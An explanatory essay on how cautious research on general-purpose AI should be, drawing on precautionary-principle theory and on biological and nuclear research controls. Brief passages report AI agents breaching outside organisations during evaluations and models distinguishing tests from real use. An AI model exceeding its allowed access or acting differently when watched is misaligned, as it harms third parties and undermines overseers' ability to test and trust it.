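# How Cautious Should Research on General-Purpose AI Be?

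## What a precautionary standard for AI research is

A precautionary standard for AI research sets what triggers protection, who must prove what, how much risk is acceptable, which measures apply, and when work may start, must stop and may resume. General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, including tasks its makers did not plan for. Researchers train such systems, experiment on them and test them inside the organisations that build them. Biologists who handle dangerous microbes and engineers who work with nuclear material follow precautionary standards, but people disagree about whether AI research needs equally strict rules.

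### General-purpose AI and the research behind it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, classifies models and systems as general-purpose if they perform a variety of tasks and do not specialise in one function or domain. Chat systems that write both prose and computer code are a familiar example. Engineers build and test narrow AI systems for one bounded task, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) classifies self-driving cars as narrow AI.

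Whether an AI system counts as general-purpose depends more on how far people can adapt it than on its subject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models of this type to other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact. A system within a single field may therefore have uses that nobody tested.

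Developers build these systems in stages. They collect and clean data, then pre-train a model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with further examples and rewards for good answers. Then they add other software, such as filters and web access, and deploy the system, making it available for its intended use.

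Research covers the training runs, the experiments and the internal testing. The line between research and deployment is blurry, partly because writers use "deployment" differently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses it to mean release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, separate external deployment, to customers or the public, from internal deployment, where a system does useful work only within the organisation that made it. A company that uses its newest model to write the code for the next one is both deploying it internally and doing research. A standard for research has to cover such use, or it will miss some of the most consequential work inside AI companies.

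AI systems can cause harm before they are released. Developers often run "helpful-only" versions of their models internally, which comply with any request, because refusals and filters get in the way of experiments. As Kwon and Casper describe, internal systems may also read the company's private code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. An employee can use such a system to cause harm on purpose, or cause it by accident with a badly written instruction. Outsiders are unlikely to notice, because no customers or journalists are using the system. In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to a report by the evaluation group METR, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests.

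Timing is also a problem, because new abilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and a developer learns of them by testing a model that already exists. If the check happens at release, the developer's staff have already had the model, and perhaps relied on it, for some time.

### The five parts

Suppose a university laboratory asks a safety committee for permission to grow a virus that spreads through the air and often kills. This case shows what each part of a standard has to specify.

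| Part | What it settles | The virus laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which facts bring the rule into force | The virus is deadly, airborne and has no vaccine, so the committee must review the project before work begins |
| Burden of proof | Who must show what | The laboratory must show that its containment works; the committee need not show that it would fail |
| Acceptable risk | How likely and how severe a harm may be before the work is off limits | The yearly chance of an infection outside the building must stay below one in a million |
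| Protective measures | What the laboratory must do to keep within that limit | Sealed rooms, filtered air, protective suits, a short list of trained staff |
| Stopping and resuming | Which events halt the work, and who may restart it | A failure of air pressure halts everything until an outside inspector has found the cause and checked the repair |

The parts of the standard depend on one another. If a laboratory must prove its work safe but the rule sets no limit on risk, the laboratory cannot know when it has proved enough. A rule that requires good protective measures but has no provision for stopping allows the work to continue after those measures have failed.

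Philosophers divide precaution into similar parts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes Daniel Steel's "tripod" of a harm condition (how bad the threat is), a knowledge condition (how well the evidence supports it) and a recommended precaution. The trigger in the table combines the harm and knowledge conditions. Steel would have a regulator first choose a safety target, then require only as much evidence of danger as it takes to keep the rule consistent. A rule is consistent if it does not also forbid the precaution it recommends. A rule against every possible harm would fail this test if the precaution itself could hurt someone. The regulator then chooses the cheapest precaution that passes.

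Alan Randall's related proposal, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents alongside Steel's, is especially relevant to research. Randall holds that a good precaution both protects people and produces evidence about the threat. The more evidence it is likely to produce, the less evidence of danger one should require before adopting it. Pausing a training run at intervals to test the unfinished model is a precaution of this type.

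### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of principles which hold that a lack of full proof of harm is no reason to omit protection. Wang (2026), in *The Ethical Principle of Risk Governance*, traces the concept to a German clean-air bill drafted in 1970, where it was called *Vorsorgeprinzip*. These principles differ considerably in what they require, as can be seen in the case of an AI laboratory that plans to train a model with ten times the computing power of its last one, without knowing what the new model will be able to do.

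The standard example of a weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It says that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", lack of full scientific certainty should not be used as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" against environmental harm. The principle addresses states and concerns the environment, so its use for AI is an analogy. On that analogy, the laboratory could not skip inexpensive protections, such as cutting the unfinished model off from the internet, on the ground that nobody has proved the model dangerous. It could still begin the run tomorrow without first showing anyone that the model is safe, and it could decline a costly measure, such as a delay of several months, by arguing that the benefit did not justify the expense. Of the five parts, the Rio text supplies a trigger and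 a loose description of the measures, but no limit on risk and no rule for stopping.

The strong version dates from January 1998, when the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American organisation, convened 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and officials at the Wingspread conference centre. Their statement, in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), differs from Rio in three respects. It applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not. It calls outright for precautionary measures. And it places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity, in a process that must be open, include those the activity may affect, and examine the alternatives, "including no action".

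Under a precautionary standard, the AI laboratory would have to give people outside the company evidence of safety before the training run began, and explain why a smaller model, a narrow one or no model at all would not serve. SEHN wrote in its account of the Wingspread meeting that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness". Taken literally, this would stop nearly all research, since no one can prove a complete absence of danger. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats that reading as a common misconception. On the better reading, the proponent must prove safety up to some threshold, whereas earlier practice made opponents prove harm up to some threshold. The Wingspread statement does not give the threshold, so the laboratory and its critics could both claim to be following it.

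The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raises a deeper objection. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, he finds the precautionary principle incoherent because a rule that restricts AI to prevent harm ignores the harm the restriction may do by withholding AI's benefits. This objection is weaker against a principle with a stated threshold for harm than against one that any threat can trigger, because few ordinary restrictions on a training run could themselves cause a catastrophe.

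### Risk and deep uncertainty

The laboratory's decision is hard partly because it does not know the odds. In decision theory, people face risk when they know the possible outcomes and the probability of each, as in roulette. They face deep uncertainty when they can name the outcomes but cannot put reliable probabilities on them. Many writers call this Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk in 1921. Weisbach's *Introduction* (2015) to a journal issue on legal decision making treats the two terms as equivalent. When people cannot even list the outcomes, their situation is usually called ignorance.

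Some economists deny that the distinction matters. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event, since their choices reveal one. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, replies that a probability inferred from someone's choices may not be worth acting on. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Jon Elster, a political scientist could be pressed into giving the odds that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would plan around the answer. Sunstein similarly doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing between 10% and 60% as the chance that AI will do horrific harm within fifty years.

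He also thinks that pure uncertainty of this kind is rare. More often the probability lies within bounds, say between 1% and 5%, and bounds can be enough to make a decision. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, a government can adopt it without knowing any probabilities, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost.

An AI laboratory can count how often a model gives dangerous answers to a set of test questions, but it has no comparable count for a model's escape from human control. Even the measured frequencies may be a poor guide to real use, because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, models now more often distinguish test settings from real ones. Models also have abilities that nobody predicted, which leaves the laboratory partly ignorant of what harms are possible.

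### Maximin, for catastrophes

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a version of the precautionary principle for decisions of this sort. It rests on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In Gardiner's illustration, which Sunstein quotes, a person who chooses option A will either receive $100 or be shot, and a person who chooses option B will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, the person should choose B, because a slap on the wrist is less bad than being shot.

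As a general rule maximin is a poor one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case in which one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5, depending on circumstances. Maximin selects the first, because 6 is more than 5. Yet if the better circumstances had a probability of 99%, the first option would be worth 6.99 on average and the second 14.90. Gardiner therefore confined the rule to cases that meet four conditions, three of which he took from the political philosopher John Rawls:

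1. The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care relatively little for what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have outcomes nobody could accept.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Where these hold, the AI laboratory would have to list its options (train now, train in stages under tight containment, do not train) and choose the one with the least bad worst case. If an uncontained run could end in a catastrophe and a contained one could not, the laboratory would have to contain it, however small it thought the danger was. If containment could not rule out the catastrophe, the laboratory would not train the model, unless the worst case of not training was as bad.

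The easiest condition to grant for AI is that we lack reliable probabilities, and a catastrophe that killed a large part of humanity would plainly be unacceptable. Experts disagree about whether the threat is credible. Sunstein attacks the condition that we care little for the gains we would give up. He argues that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also forfeit extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. This is a strong objection to abandoning general-purpose AI, but a weaker one to precautions for a single training run, where the laboratory gives up only the difference between an unprotected run and a slower, protected one. How much that difference matters depends on how much would be lost through delay.

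Sunstein does not reject maximin outright. He wants regulators to ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad ones, and what they lose by avoiding it, and he thinks they can often answer both questions without probabilities. He also observes that genetically modified crops, one of Gardiner's examples, and nuclear power, one of Elster's, now look like badly outdated cases for maximin. Both examples show how readily people judge a threat to be credible, which is a reason for care with AI too. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, goes further and disputes that his principle captures our intuitions even in its central cases. It also rejects the ranking of precautionary principles from weak to strong. The ranking is indeed rough, because maximin demands more than Wingspread when a catastrophe is possible but gives no guidance on smaller harms.

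None of these principles would give the laboratory a complete standard. Someone still has to choose the threshold of proof, the limit on risk and the events that halt a run, and those choices raise three questions. How much caution does research on general-purpose AI need, compared with biological and nuclear research? Which analogies mislead the people who have to judge, whose experience is mostly with narrow systems and human intelligence? And what unstated assumptions on both sides can critics uncover by working with the people they disagree with?

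## How biological research is restrained

In 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that had not yet harmed anyone. Researchers had recently learned to join DNA from different species, creating what they called recombinant DNA, and to copy it inside bacteria. They usually used *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Nobody could predict where the new genes might spread or what they would do.

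### The moratorium and Asilomar

A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, made the request after scientists at a 1973 conference warned of possible hazards. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) named two types of experiment to defer. One could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The committee conceded that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile work might never happen. It wanted the deferral to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading.

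Berg's committee had no power to enforce the moratorium. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that many scientists protested but everyone complied, and describes the moratorium as the first in the history of science. Time's *Doomsday* compares it with a 1939 appeal in which a few physicists asked colleagues not to publish atomic data, so that Germany could not use it. Unlike the physicists, Berg's committee wanted to stop the experiments themselves.

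In February 1975 about 150 scientists, joined by lawyers, met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed that most of the work should resume, as long as containment was as strict as the estimated risk required. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) described four grades of containment in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. The lowest required little more than laboratory coats, prompt disinfection and a ban on eating at the bench, while the highest required air locks, lowered air pressure, treatment of all waste and a shower at every exit. Berg and colleagues put more trust in biological barriers than in these physical measures. One such barrier was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and researchers were asked to test these barriers rigorously before relying on them. A few experiments,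 including work with DNA from highly dangerous organisms, remained off limits because no available containment seemed good enough.

Because much was still unknown, the participants also wanted protection to be strictest at the start, and researchers could relax it as they learned more. For instance, researchers were to keep DNA fragments from warm-blooded animals in moderate-risk containment until they had fully characterised them.

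The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, turned these recommendations into formal guidelines in 1976. NIH began to relax the guidelines within a few years, as research continued without the feared accidents, and by the early 1980s most of the originally restricted experiments needed little special review. The participants had said at Asilomar that many of the hazards might prove less serious than they suspected, and they designed the rules to be loosened in that case, though the loosening can also be read as evidence that the original fears were excessive.

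The guidelines have lasted half a century. Institutions must follow them as a condition of NIH support. Each institution must register a biosafety committee and report significant accidents within thirty days, or immediately in more dangerous cases (NIH, 2026). In August 2026 NIH proposed a replacement that would extend the rules from engineered genetic material to all biohazards (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). The proposal is open for comment until 19 October.

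Critics of Asilomar object more to who reached its conclusions than to the conclusions themselves. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia article, credits the meeting with providing the model for the NIH guidelines but calls its broader implications controversial. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of local residents examined it, then made the federal guidelines binding within the city. Asilomar's organisers had also kept biological weapons off the agenda, so the rules covered accidents but not deliberate misuse.

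### The four biosafety levels

Laboratories today use a similar scale of four biosafety levels. NIH and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) define them in a manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, first published in 1984. Each level adds to the protections of the one below.

| Level | Kind of organism | Example | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
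| 1 | Not known to cause disease in healthy adults | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Hand-washing, ordinary good practice |
| 2 | Causes disease of moderate severity | *Salmonella* | Limited access, protective cabinets for work that may splash or create droplets |
| 3 | May cause serious or fatal disease through the air | The tuberculosis bacterium | All open handling inside cabinets, air flowing inward, two sets of self-closing doors |
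| 4 | Often fatal, with no vaccine or treatment, or of unknown transmissibility and related to such an agent | Ebola virus | Air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets, an isolated zone, decontamination on leaving |

The AI company Anthropic modelled its own AI Safety Levels loosely on this scale.

In practice, biologists decide how to contain an unknown agent by starting from what it resembles and adding a margin of safety. People often say that they use the strictest containment until they know more, but the manual requires this only when a new agent is closely related to one that already requires level 4. Researchers must then handle it at level 4 until they have enough data to confirm or change that assignment. For other unfamiliar agents, laboratories are expected to assess the risk and to be cautious where information is lacking. Hospitals routinely process blood samples at level 2, although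 the samples could contain almost anything. When a new coronavirus appeared in early 2020, the CDC advised laboratories to grow it at level 3, although no vaccine or treatment existed, and to run routine tests on patients' samples at level 2.

The manual is guidance that binds a laboratory only where a funder, regulator or employer has adopted it. The levels specify only how to carry out an experiment, so they are poorly suited to deciding whether it should happen at all.

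### The H5N1 dispute

That question came up in late 2011 over research that deliberately made a dangerous virus more dangerous, which biologists call gain-of-function research. The H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do.

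The authorities intervened only when the teams tried to publish. In December 2011 the US government's biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals leave out the methods. In January 2012 influenza researchers announced a voluntary sixty-day pause, which they later extended until January 2013. A meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication, and the American board reversed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised manuscripts. Both papers had appeared in full by June. Canada meanwhile required level 4 containment for such viruses, but the United States accepted an enhanced form of level 3.

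Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH's infectious disease institute, defended the experiments. He thought that a pandemic was more likely to begin in nature than in a laboratory, and that the benefits of staying ahead of one outweighed the risks. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson (2026) replies in *The Fauci factor* that nobody had performed a risk-benefit analysis before the work began, and that the experiments could not have predicted the next pandemic anyway. He writes for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against this research, and gives Fauci's case little credit. But his complaint about timing is fair, because the main official analysis came only after a second pause.

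That second pause followed several accidents in government laboratories. In the summer of 2014 the CDC disclosed that it had potentially exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax and had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. In October the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. It could only ask researchers who already had grants, or who used private money, to stop voluntarily.

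### Rival estimates of a laboratory pandemic

During the pause, researchers tried to calculate how likely such work was to cause a pandemic. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby published one estimate in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). They multiplied the probability that a laboratory worker would catch the virus in a given year by the probability that the infection would then spread around the world.

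Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that such an infection would start a pandemic. They based the first on accident records from American level 3 laboratories that handled the most tightly regulated pathogens, which had reported four infections in at most 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. They took the second, 5% to 60%, from models of how outbreaks of a transmissible flu begin. This gave a chance of between 0.01% and 0.1% that one laboratory would start a pandemic in one year, or between about 1% and 10% for ten laboratories working for ten years. They thought such a pandemic might kill as many as 1.4 billion people. With the highest estimates of both probability and deaths, each laboratory-year would cause 1.4 million deaths on average.

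Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that these figures did not apply to his laboratory. He calculated that it would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of 3 million to 30 million.

Some of the gap comes from the choice of accident record. The infections that Lipsitch and Inglesby counted came from bacteria and fungi, and Fouchier argued that a virus laboratory should use the record for viruses, which showed no infections. This argument can justify only a small reduction in the estimated rate. If nobody has seen an event in 2,000 laboratory-years, its true rate could still be about 0.15% a year, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of years. That is nearly as high as the original 0.2%, and the upper limit for virus work is higher still, because many of those laboratories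 did not handle viruses. Infections have also occurred in other virus laboratories. SARS infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, and the Beijing infections spread to people outside the laboratory.

Nearly all of the remaining gap depends on how much the safeguards are judged to reduce the risk. Fouchier pointed to his specially built facility, experienced staff, vaccination against H5N1, antiviral drugs and plans to quarantine anyone exposed. He also doubted that a virus adapted to ferrets would spread as well among people. If seven such factors each cut the risk tenfold, independently of one another, together they would cut it by a factor of ten million. But quarantine and prompt treatment both depend on someone noticing the exposure. If a worker misses a torn glove or does not report it, both safeguards fail, so their combined effect is much smaller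 than multiplying their separate reductions would suggest.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure could well be ten or even a hundred times too high for the best laboratories, because it is an average that includes laboratories with weaker protection. Concluding that it is a million times too high requires assumptions that no accident record is long enough to test. Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that NIH hired to assess the risks and benefits, found so little data on human error in laboratories that it mostly compared the risks of different experiments and avoided absolute figures.

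### From case-by-case review to a ban

The White House issued guidance for a new review system in January 2017. The health department put the system into practice that December, and NIH lifted the funding pause at the same time. A panel in the department would review any proposal if researchers could reasonably anticipate that the work would create a more dangerous potential pandemic pathogen. The department could fund the work only if the expected benefits justified the risks and no safer method would answer the same question equally well. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first years, largely because funding agencies referred few to it. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office criticised the department for never defining "reasonably anticipated".

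A broader policy of May 2024 combined this system with separate rules for research that others could misuse. It covered more pathogens and required researchers and their institutions to identify risky projects themselves. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the 2024 policy. The office approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, more than fourteen months after the order, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office.

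The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for certain research, however good its containment. The ban covers work that could have severe consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, weakening a vaccine's protection or reviving an extinct agent. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes the ban and reads it as covering experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka.

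The rules are less absolute for borderline projects. If research might lead to one of the seven outcomes, the researcher and a local committee must assess its risks and benefits. A new independent federal board then checks that the project, with any changes to the experiments, stays outside the ban. The researcher therefore has to make the case for safety. The limit on risk is still vague, because a project is borderline if experts would expect a dangerous outcome with "non-trivial likelihood" and banned if it poses a "substantial risk", and the policy gives no number for either. Reviewers are also asked, in a footnote, to weigh the possible benefits for vaccines and treatments, which is hard to reconcile with an outright prohibition.

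The rules for stopping research are more exact. If a funded project turns out to meet the definition of banned research, the scientist must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. Anyone who fails to recognise and report such a result may lose current funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

Much of this system was still incomplete in early October 2026. The government had until 18 October to set up the federal board and until mid-November to issue guidance, and institutions had until January 2027 to form their committees. The 2025 suspension remained in force in the meantime, so borderline projects had to wait.

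Some infectious disease specialists think the ban will lead to deaths. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology says the country should invest in safe facilities and training and not risk prohibiting research that helps detect and treat disease. Experts cited in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) similarly fear that the ban will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The strength of their objection depends on how often the banned experiments have produced something useful that safer research could not, which Fauci and his critics also disagreed about.

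### Who escapes the rules

All of these American policies work mainly through funding. An institution that takes federal money for life sciences must also look for dangerous work funded by others and report it each year. The U.S. Government acknowledges that a company that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures. Stopping all such research would require an act of Congress. Separate laws control who may possess certain listed pathogens, but they do not apply to every experiment that might create a new one. In 2017, for example, it emerged that a Canadian university team, paid by an American drug company, had reconstructed the extinct horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox. US rules on funded research had given the government no opportunity to review the project.

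Enforcement is uneven even among people who accept federal money. It begins with scientists' own declarations about their research, although the new board may audit up to a quarter of declarations that a project is harmless. EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that passed NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, submitted a progress report on that work almost two years late, in 2021, and blamed NIH's online system for the delay. The health department barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years, but only in January 2025.

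Computer work is largely exempt too. Researchers may use software to design new forms of biological agents unless an institution or country on the government's list of concern is involved. But the ban applies once they plan to make what they have designed. The White House science office is to set up a group to monitor how AI changes this kind of research.

### Mirror life, a ban before the thing exists

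The 2026 ban also covers mirror organisms, which nobody has made. In all known life, DNA is built from "right-handed" components and proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror organism would reverse both. It could not evolve from existing life, because every such molecule would have to reverse at once, but biologists might eventually build a mirror bacterium.

In December 2024, 38 scientists urged researchers not to create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) argues that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules and might barely respond to reversed ones. Many of the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check would fail to control mirror bacteria for the same reason. A mirror bacterium might therefore cause fatal infections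 in people, animals and plants, and spread through ecosystems like an invasive species. The scientists call their analysis "necessarily uncertain", but they could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species.

Several of the authors had wanted to build mirror organisms. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that some of them received a $3 million grant from the US National Science Foundation in 2019 to design and build mirror cells. One recipient, the biochemist Kate Adamala, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that she could list the steps needed to build one. Their change of mind is good evidence that they were not exaggerating the risks of a rival's research, though it does not show that they are right about the biology.

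Adamala and colleagues considered containment and rejected it, because even high-containment laboratories have accidents, and once a safely weakened mirror bacterium existed, someone else could remove its weaknesses or repeat the method without them. Medicines could not protect every species at risk. The benefits looked small, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living organism. Adamala and colleagues therefore recommend that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also recommend preventing the production of key precursors, such as a complete mirror genome, while leaving research on individual mirror molecules unrestricted. Berg's committee had asked for a delay while scientists assessed the hazard, but the recommendation against mirror organisms has no end date, and anyone who wants to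 lift it bears the burden of proof.

The warning has since gained official support. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) describes catastrophic harm as plausible and the benefits as few, and repeats the estimate that mirror life is at least a decade away. BBC Science Focus reports that the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to make mirror life was growing. The board's brief, as quoted by the United Nations University, describes the risks of mirror molecules as low but those of mirror life that can reproduce as "extraordinarily high". Several American funders have refused to support attempts to create mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, whereas UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused.

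Opinions differ on which research to forbid. Some scientists would draw the line at mirror ribosomes, mirror-image versions of the cell's machinery for making proteins, and discussions continue about which other technologies to avoid. Drawing the line earlier gives more protection and more time to react, but blocks more harmless research. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) favour early action in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a report for the RAND research institute. According to the key points reprinted by Homeland Security News Wire, they reject starting carefully and adjusting as evidence arrives, because there would be few reliable warning signs and the first successful experiment might already be impossible to contain.

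That approach was the core of the Asilomar settlement, where it worked because researchers could learn from small, contained experiments. For mirror life, the RAND researchers recommend cooperation with other scientific powers, especially China, because mirror life could endanger everyone no matter who creates it. The American ban on federal funding does not bind foreign governments, and it does not yet stop private American laboratories from trying to create mirror life.

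## How nuclear and high-energy physics research is restrained

In 1942 physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, warned that the explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy from fusion might then heat more air, and the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. As with mirror life, nobody could safely test this, because a single bad result might have killed everyone.

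Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory, thought an atomic bomb was very unlikely to ignite the air. Nautilus quotes him as saying in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute", because he had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. J. Robert Oppenheimer took the warning seriously enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's reactor research. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men concluded that only further experiments could confirm that the air would not ignite. When the first bomb, Trinity, exploded in July 1945, nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the scientists were relying on theory.

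### The Los Alamos calculation

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the theory a year after Trinity in a classified Los Alamos report, LA-602. They used a bounding calculation, in which the analyst chooses every assumption to make the disaster more likely and then checks whether it is still impossible. The argument has five steps.

1. **The condition for disaster.** The reaction can spread only if fusion in each newly heated region of air releases energy faster than the region loses it.
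2. **The energy released.** When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, the most energetic likely result is a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), with 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. The physicists assumed that every fusion released this much. They also assumed that nuclei fused whenever they collided with enough energy to overcome their electrical repulsion.
3. **The energy lost.** Hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give off X-rays as the nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes.
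4. **The safety factor.** The physicists divided the rate of loss by the rate of release. If the result is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out. It was above 1 at every temperature, but it fell as the air became hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 near 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees.
5. **The size of the bomb.** Alpha particles from the reaction travel about 57 metres through air, so the hot region would need roughly that radius to keep their energy inside. Heating so much air to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium. In the Trinity bomb, roughly one kilogram underwent fission.

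Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* reproduces a passage in which the physicists called the safety factor of only 1.6 the one disquieting feature of their result. But that factor applies only at a temperature that no bomb could produce. Bethe (1946) estimated that the air around an atomic bomb reached about a million degrees, about 100,000 times cooler. At a million degrees, nitrogen nuclei almost never come close enough to fuse.

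Bethe supported the calculation with evidence from the stars. The elements in air and water are also abundant in stars, where they take millions or billions of years to burn at temperatures of up to about 20 million degrees. He treated this evidence as supplementary because astronomers had derived the temperatures inside stars from theory. He also insisted that scientists repeat the safety analysis before testing any improved bomb.

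Despite their calculation, the three physicists allowed for a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some more complicated way. They called for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen fused less readily than Teller's group had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the government wanted the data.

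### "Three in a million"

Many accounts of the Manhattan Project claim that its leaders accepted a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The figure comes from a 1959 magazine article in which the novelist Pearl S. Buck recalled a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her account, in which Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than "approximately three in one million". Buck adds that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

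There are good reasons to doubt this story. Buck published it seventeen years after Compton's talk with Oppenheimer, and Wiescher and Langanke mention no such number when they summarise Compton's own account of that talk. It is also unclear how anyone could have calculated the probability, since the method in LA-602 yields a ratio of energy lost to energy gained, not a probability of ignition. When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

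Compton may still have named a limit, even if nobody calculated a probability to compare with it. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* concludes that he probably did, since he lived until 1962 and never disputed Buck's article. His silence is weak evidence, because people leave many inaccurate articles uncorrected. With a world population of about 2.3 billion, such a limit would have meant accepting about 7,000 deaths on average. Because of this story, the probability that people lose control of advanced AI systems has a proposed name, the "Compton constant".

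The scientists secretly chose whatever limit they had in mind and judged their own work against it. The public learned of the question only years later.

### Licences and layers of protection

Nuclear reactors are under much stricter outside control. Behrens and Özcan explain in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that national regulators decide how much risk is acceptable and operators must prove that their plants stay within it. Operators need separate licences to build, run and dismantle a plant. Inspectors visit regularly, and the regulator can withdraw a licence. American universities need licences for their research reactors too. Unlike the American rules on dangerous biology, these requirements do not depend on who pays for the work.

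The United States and France define acceptable risk with numerical limits, while British regulators rely more on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use and setting. A British operator must list the hazards and reduce each risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth.

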